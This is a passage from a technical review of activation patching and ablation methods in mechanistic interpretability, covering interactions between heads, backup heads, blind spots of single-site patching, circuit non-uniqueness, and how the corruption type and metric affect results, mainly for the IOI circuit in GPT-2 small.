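| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of any head in the model, but an almost equal and opposite interaction cancels most of it. Head 9.6 even has a negative score under noising, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this head, one of the three main name movers, hurts performance on the task.

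Copy suppression probably explains part of the difference between noising and denoising head 9.9. Noising 9.9 in the clean run also weakens the suppression of "Mary", which offsets some of the loss. An ABC prompt normally contains no "Mary" for the negative name movers to attend to, so they can't suppress what denoising 9.9 adds.

The earlier heads in the circuit show the opposite pattern. Denoising induction head 5.5 restores the signal that a name has appeared before, but the logit difference hardly changes because an ABC prompt has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. The signal only helps in combination with the right names, much like A in the AND circuit.

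Each ranking therefore misses different heads. If a researcher keeps the top 26 heads, the number in the published circuit, denoising leaves out eight of the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, while noising includes all nine. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising.

The two rankings can agree and both be wrong. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead of replacing them, noising and denoising nearly agree, but noising, like denoising, then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. The scores are also averages over prompts whose effects vary widely. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the pure effect's standard deviation across prompt pairs is larger than its mean.

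### Interactions between particular heads

A head's interaction compares it with the whole rest of the model, so it doesn't identify which other heads are responsible. For that, Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the cross-interaction, which for two heads A and B is

cross-interaction = (effect of noising both) − (effect of noising A) − (effect of noising B)

Cross-interactions have the opposite sign convention from interactions. A cross-interaction is the change in A's effect when B is removed, whereas a positive interaction means that A matters more when the rest of the model is intact. In the AND circuit, noising A, noising B and noising both each have an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the OR circuit, noising A or B alone has no effect and noising both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

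When a circuit has more than two heads, every pair, triple and larger group can add its own interaction term. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form more than 67 million such groups, so nobody can measure all the terms separately.

The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a previous token, duplicate token or induction head. The largest (−0.503) was between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. A chain should produce this pattern, because without the S-inhibition heads, less of the upstream signal reaches the name movers, so losing the upstream heads too does less additional damage.

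Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, found the same thing with a different method. They chose ten heads from the circuit and ran GPT-2 small with each of their 1,024 subsets mean-ablated. For each pair of heads, they looked for the subset of other heads in which the two behaved most like an AND (synergy) and the subset in which they behaved most like an OR (redundancy). Induction head 5.5 and the four S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy (0.003). Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 had a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 0.226, which fits Wang and colleagues' description of two routes for the same signal.

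The same pair of heads can show both synergy and redundancy, depending on which other heads are active. Pairs of name movers had an average synergy of 0.272 and an average redundancy of 0.165, although the paper describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant. You couldn't see both effects from a single number per pair. Aghilar and colleagues also prove that measuring pairs isn't always enough. Suppose three switches are each set by a fair coin flip, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Knowing one or two of the switches doesn't help predict the output, so any score that measures such help is zero, even though the three switches together determine the output completely.

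Components can also overlap where researchers expected them to form a chain. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The original study described the early MLP layers as relying on one another, except that layer 2 doesn't rely on layer 1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating layer 1's MLP lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating layer 2's lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that the two layers partly do the same job. Layers 2 and 3 also had a positive cross-interaction, of 0.134.

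A positive cross-interaction doesn't always indicate a backup, though. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have one. Noising negative name mover 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, which is recorded as an effect of −1.25. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the effect is only −0.62. The change from −1.25 to −0.62 is positive because head 10.7 lowers the logit difference less without head 8.6, not because another component has taken over a function.

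### Backup heads that do not gain

The results for the backup name movers are the most puzzling. Four of these heads resemble name movers, and three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have negative interactions, as expected of heads that duplicate what other components do. If they duplicated what the name movers do, removing the name movers should make these three heads matter more, but their cross-interactions with the name movers as a group are all within 0.02 of zero. The fourth, head 10.6, gains about 0.10.

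Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't offer a mechanism for this. The two measurements are compatible, because an interaction compares a head with everything else in the model. Something in the clean run reduces the effect of these three heads, but it isn't necessarily the name movers.

Total effects may also hide a real gain. Wang and colleagues selected the backup heads by their *direct* effects after removing the name movers. A head could write more towards "Mary" after that removal and still have the same total effect, if the other backups compensate more when it is removed too. Which heads are removed evidently matters, since head 10.10 gains 0.05 when only name mover 9.9 is removed but nothing when all three name movers are.

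The clearest changes are in backup heads that don't resemble name movers. Head 11.2, which mostly copies the first "John", has an effect of −0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 without the name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of change as a search method. They remove a known set of heads, such as the three name movers, and rank every other head by how much its own ablation effect grows. This growth equals the sum of all interactions, of any order, that link the head to the removed set, so two extra runs per head replace many separate measurements. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head on every measure taken from the intact model, as B did in the toy network.

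The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation and 50% for guessing. Removing three other heads, which did similar damage, gave only about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on disturbing the model.

This need not contradict the finding that the effects of three backup heads don't grow, because a head's effect can grow on one measure and not on another. Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zeros and measured changes in the whole output distribution, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from ABC prompts and measured only the logit difference between the two names.

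### Ablating everything costs less than ablating the circuit

Cross-interactions between large groups of heads can be even bigger. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating just the 26 heads caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result.

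The effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating these heads alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they normally help the model predict the correct name. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the first effect minus the second, −1.44 − 1.08 = −2.52.

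This matters for faithfulness tests, which ablate everything outside a proposed circuit. The 1.44 comes from such a test and measures what the outside heads do while the circuit is working, so it doesn't show that they do the opposite when the circuit fails. Adding up the individual scores of the 118 heads doesn't give 1.44 either.

### What less-than-additive effects mean

Researchers often describe components as redundant when ablating them together does less damage than the sum of their separate effects. The AND and OR circuits show why this can be misleading. If either of two components is enough, removing one does no damage and removing both does a lot, so the joint effect is *more* than additive. One would expect a less-than-additive effect from a chain of components, where breaking a second link does little further damage.

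Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, shows how much depends on this. The study used Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three features found by sparse autoencoders, mostly from the same biological pathway. He removed each group's features singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured how much features in layer 17 changed. With d for the size of a change, the score was

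ratio = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

Of 5,000 combined effects on later features, 94.1% were less than additive, 5.8% were about additive, and seven (0.14%) were more than additive. The average ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from one pathway. After two features were removed, removing the third usually made almost no difference.

The measurements are consistent across the eight groups, but they don't show redundancy in the sense of one feature substituting for another. Each group had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so the earlier features could well affect the later ones. If three features formed a chain, and removing any one of them had the same effect of 1 as removing all three, the ratio would be 0.33. A floor effect would look similar, since a second removal can't reduce a later feature that the first has already switched off.

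The formula also discards signs, so separate effects of +1, +1 and −1 that add up exactly to a combined effect of +1 get a ratio of 0.33 too. If the low ratios came from features duplicating their pathway's information, the one group that mixed two pathways should have been closer to additive, but its ratio was 0.56, lower than the average for the others. The near absence of more-than-additive effects is, if anything, evidence against backups among the features that Kendiukhov tested.

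*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. It calls pairs of heads in the same layer redundant because removing both has less effect than the sum of removing each separately. For one pair in the first layer, the separate drops in the logit difference add up to 2.244, while removing both heads causes a drop of only 0.732. At least one of the separate drops must be 1.122 or more, so removing both heads does less damage than removing that one alone, which wouldn't happen if the heads were redundant. Perhaps each head's output is misleading without the other's to balance it.

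Results can also depend on how many heads a researcher ablates. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of heads involved in sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), ablating the top six heads together produced only 17–24% of the sum of their separate effects. For the top ten, the joint effect was about equal to the sum for one form of sycophancy and 27–48% larger than the sum for two others. A description of heads as redundant or not redundant should therefore specify the exact set of heads and the measure used.

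### When patching and ablation disagree without any interaction

Interventions can disagree even when components don't interact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that even if the effects of all components just add up, each patch on its own can flip a model's decision while no ablation on its own does.

The proof is a small example. Suppose a model answers "yes" if the sum of two components' outputs is positive and "no" if it is negative. On one prompt each component writes +1, so the sum is 2 and the answer is "yes". On another prompt each writes −0.5, so the sum is −1 and the answer is "no". Now take the second prompt and change one component:

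- Patching in its output from the first prompt changes −0.5 to +1. The sum rises to 0.5, and the answer flips to "yes".
- Ablating it changes −0.5 to 0. The sum rises only to −0.5, and the answer is still "no".

Both components give the same result. The construction extends to any larger number of components if the cut-off between "yes" and "no" is adjusted so that the sum on the second prompt is always 1 below it. Neither component reacts to the other, so there is no backup or interaction. The patch moves the sum by the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts (1.5), while the ablation moves it by the output on the second prompt alone (0.5). Khemais shows that neither quantity limits the other. A researcher who saw only the patching and ablation results might suspect self-repair where none exists.

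Khemais ablates by editing the model's weights, which is arithmetically the same as setting an output to zero. In a small transformer trained to look up values in a list, he also found that patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases, while the model still answered 57% of inputs correctly after he ablated the same site. That difference is real, but the model still depends heavily on this site, since it got 43% of inputs wrong after the ablation.

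A similar gap appears in GPT-2 small. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replaced a layer's output at the last token of factual prompts with either zeros or the layer's output from another prompt that was about equally difficult for the model. The first MLP layer ranked 1st of 24 attention and MLP layers by the effect of swapping in another prompt's output, but only 9th by zero ablation and 11th by DLA. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in that layer's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer, "Yahoo", from 1st place to 95th.

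The explanation seems to be that the first MLP layer carries information about which kind of fact the prompt asks for. Using a replacement from a prompt with a different subject but the same relation (both about citizenship, for example) reduced the effect of the swap by more than half. Keeping the subject and changing the relation reduced it much less. Replacing the layer's output with zeros removes this information, whereas a swap gives later layers the wrong information, which on average did more than twice as much damage by the paper's measure. Guo and colleagues also held the late layers at their clean outputs during the swap, which removed 82% of its effect. Most of the damage therefore came from how later layers used the wrong information, which is why DLA ranked the layer so low.

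## Different mechanisms with identical single-site results

A different mechanism, in which W did nothing and E always wrote −2, would have given the same noising scores as the toy network. Kadu and colleagues offer a systematic way to find such alternatives. They start from the fact that an experiment can distinguish two hypotheses only if it reaches an internal state at which they predict different outputs. The researcher chooses what to patch in, but the model determines how later components respond, so patching one site at a time reaches only some combinations of component outputs.

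### An interaction that single-site patching cannot detect

Suppose component B copies component A, and both write 1 on the clean prompt. With a and b for their outputs, consider two hypotheses about the logit difference:

hypothesis 1: a + b

hypothesis 2: a + b + (a − 1)(b − a)

If a researcher patches A, B copies the new value, so b − a is 0 and the extra term disappears. If the researcher patches B, A stays at 1, so a − 1 is 0 and the term also disappears. The two hypotheses therefore predict the same result for every single-site patch, whatever the patched value.

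| Intervention | a | b | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A set to 0, B copies it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0, B held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two hypotheses differ only in the last row. In the clean run, B's effect is 1 under both. When A is set to 0, B's effect is still 1 under hypothesis 1 but 0 under hypothesis 2. Using B's clean-run effect to describe what happens after A changes therefore assumes hypothesis 1. The single-site results don't limit the size of the resulting error, because multiplying the extra term by 1,000 would leave them all unchanged.

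*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists other assumptions behind activation patching studies, including that the patched components account for all causal pathways and that a patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit.

The general definition needs a set R of states that the experiment reaches and a class F of hypotheses, each of which predicts the output from the state z (here the pair a, b). The *blind space* of the experiment is

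{h in F : h(z) = 0 for every z in R}

F must be a linear space, so that the difference between two hypotheses is also in F. The experiment can distinguish two hypotheses exactly when their difference lies outside the blind space. The blind space is the formal version of a blind spot, and a researcher can work it out from the recorded states before looking at any output. The researcher must choose F first, because functions that agree at a limited number of states can differ arbitrarily elsewhere.

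More experiments can only shrink the blind space. Patching A while holding B at 1, much as path patching freezes components off the chosen route, reveals the term (a − 1)(b − a). If the researcher used only this patch and the patch of B, the term (a − 1)(b − 1) would stay hidden, although ordinary patching of A would detect it. Using all three kinds of patch still misses (a − 1)(b − a)(b − 1), which is −2 when A is at 0 and B is at 2.

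### How much can stay hidden

To count the hypotheses that single-site patching fails to separate in the example, let F be the set of all polynomials in a and b of degree at most 3. Each has ten coefficients, for 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³, so F has ten dimensions.

Patching A produces states on the line b = a, and patching B produces states on the line a = 1. On each line, a cubic in a and b reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. The lines cross at the clean state, so together they determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent quantities. Patching A or B alone cannot detect the other three dimensions, which are spanned by (a − 1)(b − a), a(a − 1)(b − a) and b(a − 1)(b − a).

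With k sites, the class has (k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)/6 dimensions, but patching the sites one at a time determines only 3k + 1 of them.

| Sites | Dimensions of the cubic class | Fixed by single-site patching | Hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 | 71.4% |

These shares are fractions of the possible terms, not of the terms a model is likely to contain. A five-site circuit whose effects add up has no interactions for single-site patching to miss. Patching all sites jointly, with four values for each, would determine every coefficient in the class, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of sites.

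The table also assumes that each site is a straight-line function of earlier ones, b = ma + c. Kadu and colleagues prove that other connections give different results. Single-site patching misses a polynomial interaction only if the polynomial is zero at every state the patching reaches. The factor a − 1 makes it zero at the states with B patched. For the states with A patched, a straight line requires one more factor of degree 1, so single-site patching can miss interactions of degree 2 or higher. If A's output reaches B through a normalisation, those states lie on a curve whose equation has degree 4. Patching can then miss only interactions of degree 5 or higher, so the cubic class has no blind space. For a softmax over two keys or a sigmoid gate, no nonzero polynomial is zero along the whole curve, so single-site patching misses no polynomial interaction.

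If B follows A by any rule b = e(a), the term (a − 1)(b − e(a)) is zero on every single-site patch. The softmax result excludes this term only because, with a softmax, it isn't a polynomial and so falls outside the class. The result therefore doesn't help a researcher who considers such terms possible.

These cases are all idealised, with one number per site and responses that follow a curve exactly. They don't show that a real transformer has interactions that single-site patching cannot detect.

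### How visible the interaction is in trained models

Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks, including IOI. Each run patched the outputs of two attention layers, separately and together. They reduced each output to a single number by projecting it onto the direction that DLA uses for the logit difference.

Within the cubic class, the hidden term was small but never exactly zero under single-site patching, because B's responses to A in a trained model scatter around a line instead of lying on it. To measure how small the term was, the team fitted the line b = ma + c to the responses, which gives the predicted interaction (a − a₀)(b − ma − c), where a₀ is A's clean value. They then computed the mean square of this term over the single-site states and over the states with both sites patched.

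The predicted interaction's mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single-site patching in 171 of the 185 runs. A tenfold difference in mean square is only a little over a threefold difference in typical size, and some arbitrary polynomials also reach ratios near ten. But in 180 runs the predicted interaction had a higher ratio than 95% of 200 random polynomials, so the geometry identifies an interaction that single-site patching is especially bad at detecting.

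The ratio was highest where patching A barely changed B's output. That makes sense because single-site patches then rarely move both outputs far from their clean values at once.

The result shows how detectable such an interaction would be, but not that the models contain one. The team also chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts. In an earlier comparison, 105 runs had an interaction that joint patching appeared to constrain less than single-site patching did. Most of these cases arose because the single-site patches extrapolated beyond the values on the clean and replacement prompts, while the joint patches did not. Matching the ranges reduced the number to nine.

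### Testing whether an effect carries over

A more direct test is to change A and measure B's effect again. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with A's output set to u and B's set to v. The *four-point contrast* is

[Y(u, v) − Y(u, clean)] − [Y(clean, v) − Y(clean, clean)]

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed to u, and the second is its effect in the clean run. If the contrast is 0, B's effect is the same in both cases. In the example, setting both u and v to 0 gives (0 − 1) − (1 − 2) = 0 under hypothesis 1 and (0 − 0) − (1 − 2) = 1 under hypothesis 2.

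The contrast holds B at its clean output when only A changes, which the cross-interaction between two heads does not do. The contrast therefore measures only how the rest of the model combines the outputs of A and B.

Kadu and colleagues applied it to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. They tested all 12 pairings of four S-inhibition heads with three name movers on three prompts. Of the 36 runs, 31 passed their screening, and each covered 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, the typical (root-mean-square) contrast was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Reusing the name mover's effect after changing the S-inhibition head would therefore usually introduce only a small error. Individual combinations could produce larger errors. The largest contrast in each run had a median of 17.4% of the typical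 effect.

The team then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight other templates. The typical contrast had to stay below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, in at least seven templates, and it did so in all eight. The 0.10-logit limit was generous, at more than ten times the original result. As a percentage of the full range, the contrast was still small but somewhat larger than in the original runs, at 0.519% to 0.882% across the eight templates compared with 0.427%.

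The experiment shows that the later layers and the final normalisation combine the two heads' outputs almost additively. But it fixes what the name mover writes, which blocks the route through the name mover's attention that S-inhibition heads mainly use. A name mover left free to respond would change its output when the S-inhibition head changes, so the experiment doesn't show that a researcher can patch the two heads separately and add up the results.

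It is unclear whether the small contrast is special to this circuit. As controls, Kadu and colleagues paired the same name movers with four early heads that have no known role in IOI. Only 111 of 268 control runs produced contrasts clearly above the computation's rounding noise, compared with all 281 runs with S-inhibition heads. The registered plan required both groups to be clearly above that noise, so the comparison is unresolved and they treat the whole result as exploratory. Clearer control results would still have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

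The team tested whether a cubic polynomial fitted to single-site data could predict the contrasts without the extra runs. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing 0 every time. The cubic described the network poorly in any case, because even when fitted to joint data it had an error of 0.043, also worse than guessing 0. But the much larger error from single-site data is what one would expect if those data barely constrain the interaction.

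### Whether circuit explanations are unique

Kadu and colleagues' hypotheses only predict an output from a few numbers, but the same problem arises for whole circuits. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and three co-authors listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks. Several different circuits, and several interpretations of what they compute, met the field's usual criteria at the same time, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) concludes that even correct causal methods may recover many explanations of the same behaviour.

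*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trained small networks on Boolean tasks and found only a weak link between sparsity and having a unique circuit. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, which suggests that language models may also lack unique circuits.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same thing in GPT-2. They searched for a small set of connections that performs IOI when all other connections carry zeros, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Across 20 such searches, the sets shared 11 of the 7,382 connections used in total.

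They also prove that alternatives of this kind should exist if the effects of connections are roughly additive. A large model has so many subsets of connections that some with little overlap must have nearly the same total effect, and small differences in that total don't change the model's top answer.

Chen and colleagues argue that these alternatives are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which become active only after the model is damaged. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because a set of connections that works when everything else is set to zero need not do the same job in the intact model. For example, their smallest set gets 86.7% of prompts right with just three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

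Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the correct name in the intact model. With no input to its keys, it must attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers "John" more and leaves "Mary" ahead. This would solve IOI by counting names, but the head doesn't do this when the rest of the model is running. The full model doesn't rely on the three connections as a chain, since removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

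Separate sets of components can also produce the same result without being alternative mechanisms. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models questions with an intermediate step, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. He selected 12 neurons for each question. Replacing their activations with those from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France"). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

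Of the 28 cases in which the full group changed the preferred answer, 17 had two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it alone. A threshold can explain this. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 logits and six neurons each reduce that lead by 1. Any three are enough to change the answer, so the first three and the last three both work, although all six contribute to a single sum. Yavuz's results fit this account fairly well. A scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets, and non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model's lead was small (13 of 15 cases below 4 logits, compared with 4 of 13 above).

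Makou and colleagues make the general objection that different circuits may implement the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. Some searches used common tokens and others used rare ones. The circuits worked broadly on both, though they looked specialised for one or the other. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In another test, activations from prompts with common tokens could substitute for those from prompts with rare ones, and vice versa. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the methods distinguished the two.

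This partly answers the worry about uniqueness, since a researcher who finds a second circuit hasn't necessarily found a second mechanism. But the result covers only circuits found by one search method on fairly simple tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the search method, the kind of ablation, the metric and other settings for IOI in GPT-2 small, using only options from published software. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Of the two most common descriptions, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

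Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Their agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they don't seem interchangeable in the way that Makou and colleagues' circuits were. Much of this disagreement is uninformative, because about a third of the circuits had only ten connections and the smallest circuits did little better than guessing. The larger circuits are a better test, and some sizes reached 95% accuracy. But agreement never exceeded 0.047 at any size, so even circuits that usually gave the right answer tended to fail on different prompts.

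## What the choice of corrupted prompt and metric hides

Before patching, a researcher has to choose a corrupted prompt and a way to score the answer. These choices determine which components can show an effect.

If a component produces the same output on both prompts, the measured effect of patching it is exactly 0, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that deal with the person's identity, but not those that recognise a political leader or make the model answer with a country, because those produce the same output on both prompts.

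Researchers usually choose a matched prompt to isolate one difference. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, while patching with activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" isolates the language. It is a mistake to treat the resulting list of components as the whole mechanism.

### What stays the same in IOI

The table, adapted from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda, shows four ways to corrupt the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

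| Names in corrupted prompt | Right answer | Differs from clean prompt | Same as clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer and its position | One of two names repeats |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The answer | One of two names repeats, and the answer comes first |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Alice | Both names | One of two names repeats, and the answer comes first |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | The names, and whether one repeats | The next word should be a name |

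In the first three rows, the model still has to find the names and notice that one of them repeats. A duplicate token head detects a repetition in both the original and corrupted prompts, so patching it can only reveal differences in which name repeats and where. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names has no repetition, so patching can show the effect of the signal that a name has appeared before.

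The effect of patching the S-inhibition heads depends heavily on the corrupted prompt, even when the clean prompt stays the same. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula in which the logit difference is about 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, or 3.30 when both are intact. Suppose a researcher patches these heads' outputs from a corrupted prompt into the clean run. If the corrupted prompt is "Mary, John, Mary", both signals are inverted and the logit difference falls by 6.60. With "John, Mary, Mary", only the name signal is inverted, and the fall is 1.98. With "Alice, Bob, Bob", the name signal drops to 0, and the fall is 0.99.

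Mean ablation has the same limitation, although it uses a set of reference prompts instead of one. Suppose a head raises the logit of every name by 4 on every prompt, and raises the right name's logit by another 3. Averaging the head's output over many prompts with different names mostly removes the 3 but keeps the 4. Mean ablation therefore removes the head's preference for the right name but keeps its general support for names. A head that only supported names in general would show no effect.

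In the ABC prompts that Wang and colleagues averaged over, the next word should still be a name, and averaging within each template preserves whatever is specific to that template's grammar. Identifying the 26 heads therefore explains how GPT-2 small predicts one of the two names over the other, but not how it predicts a name rather than another kind of word.

### Gaussian noise and token replacement

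Zhang and Nanda tested how much denoising results depend on the type of corruption. They compared token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones, with adding Gaussian noise to the tokens' embeddings. Meng and colleagues had used Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings to argue that GPT models recall facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

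Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring a window of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, but when they replaced tokens instead, the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" studies indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. It corrupts only S2, the second mention of the subject, by adding noise to it or replacing it with the other name. It then restores one attention head at a time, averages the effect over 500 prompts, and counts a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean. One of its three metrics is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution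 is from that of the clean run.

| Corruption | Metric | Name movers | S-inhibition | Induction and duplicate token | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 3.0, 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
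| Noise | Probability | none | 7.9, 8.6 | 3.0, 5.5, 0.10 (wrong sign) | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | none | 7.9, 8.6 | 5.5, 0.10 (wrong sign) | 10.7, 11.10 |

Every detected head belongs to the published circuit, but no combination detected more than one of the three name movers. Some of these misses may come from the threshold, which depends on how widely the effects of all heads are spread. A few heads with very large effects can raise it above the effects of other heads.

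The choice of token to corrupt mattered even more. When Zhang and Nanda left S2 alone and corrupted the first two names instead, five of the six combinations found all three name movers, but none of the six found an S-inhibition head. With replacement, this is another case of the AND problem, because the corrupted prompt has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy.

Duplicate token head 0.10 had the wrong sign only with noise. In the noisy runs, the head largely stops attending from the second "John" to the first, probably because it is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly. This explains why the head stops working in the corrupted run, but not why restoring its clean output makes the answer worse.

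Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the indirect object. With noise, their average weights on the two names are 0.26 and 0.21. This near-even split doesn't by itself show disruption, because removing the information about which name repeats could also cause it.

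A second experiment is better evidence. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference with token replacement (a share of 1.04), but only about half with noise (0.49). Both names were still in the prompt and the heads that distinguish between them had their clean outputs, so the noise must have affected something else too.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate localisation. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, token replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, attention heads 3.0 and 3.6 stood out with both methods and all three metrics, although many other heads also stood out with noise.

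In Zhang and Nanda's lists for the greater-than task, each method found five helpful heads as measured by logit difference, and three of them (7.10, 9.1 and 10.4) were the same. They describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint, which understates this overlap.

They recommend token replacement where possible. I think that's right, but patching can still miss mechanisms that both prompts share. A replacement similar enough to keep the model working normally leaves more of the computation unchanged, and patching can't detect the unchanged part.

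### How the metric hides components

In the table above, logit difference detected negative name mover 11.10 with token replacement but probability did not, because a probability can't fall below 0. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, most of what was possible, but the threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027.

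Unlike probabilities, logits have no lower bound. Suppose the model can only answer "Mary" or "John", and a head lowers the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") by 2. If the difference was 0, the probability of "Mary" drops from 50% to 12%. If it was −6, the probability drops from 0.25% to 0.03%, which is easy to miss even though the head lowered the logit difference by the same amount.

When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the original answer's probability was about 0.0005. Probability then missed both negative name movers, while logit difference still detected them. This problem is specific to combining probability with denoising. In the clean run, "Mary" has a probability of about 0.48, so it has room to rise when a negative head is noised.

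A low starting probability can also exaggerate effects. In a 2023 study of arithmetic, Alessandro Stolfo and two colleagues used a score that includes the change in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. This ratio is 49 for a rise from 0.001 to 0.05 but 0.5 for a rise from 0.10 to 0.15, although the absolute increases are almost equal. Zhang and Nanda got an extremely sharp peak with this score and traced it to the tiny denominators.

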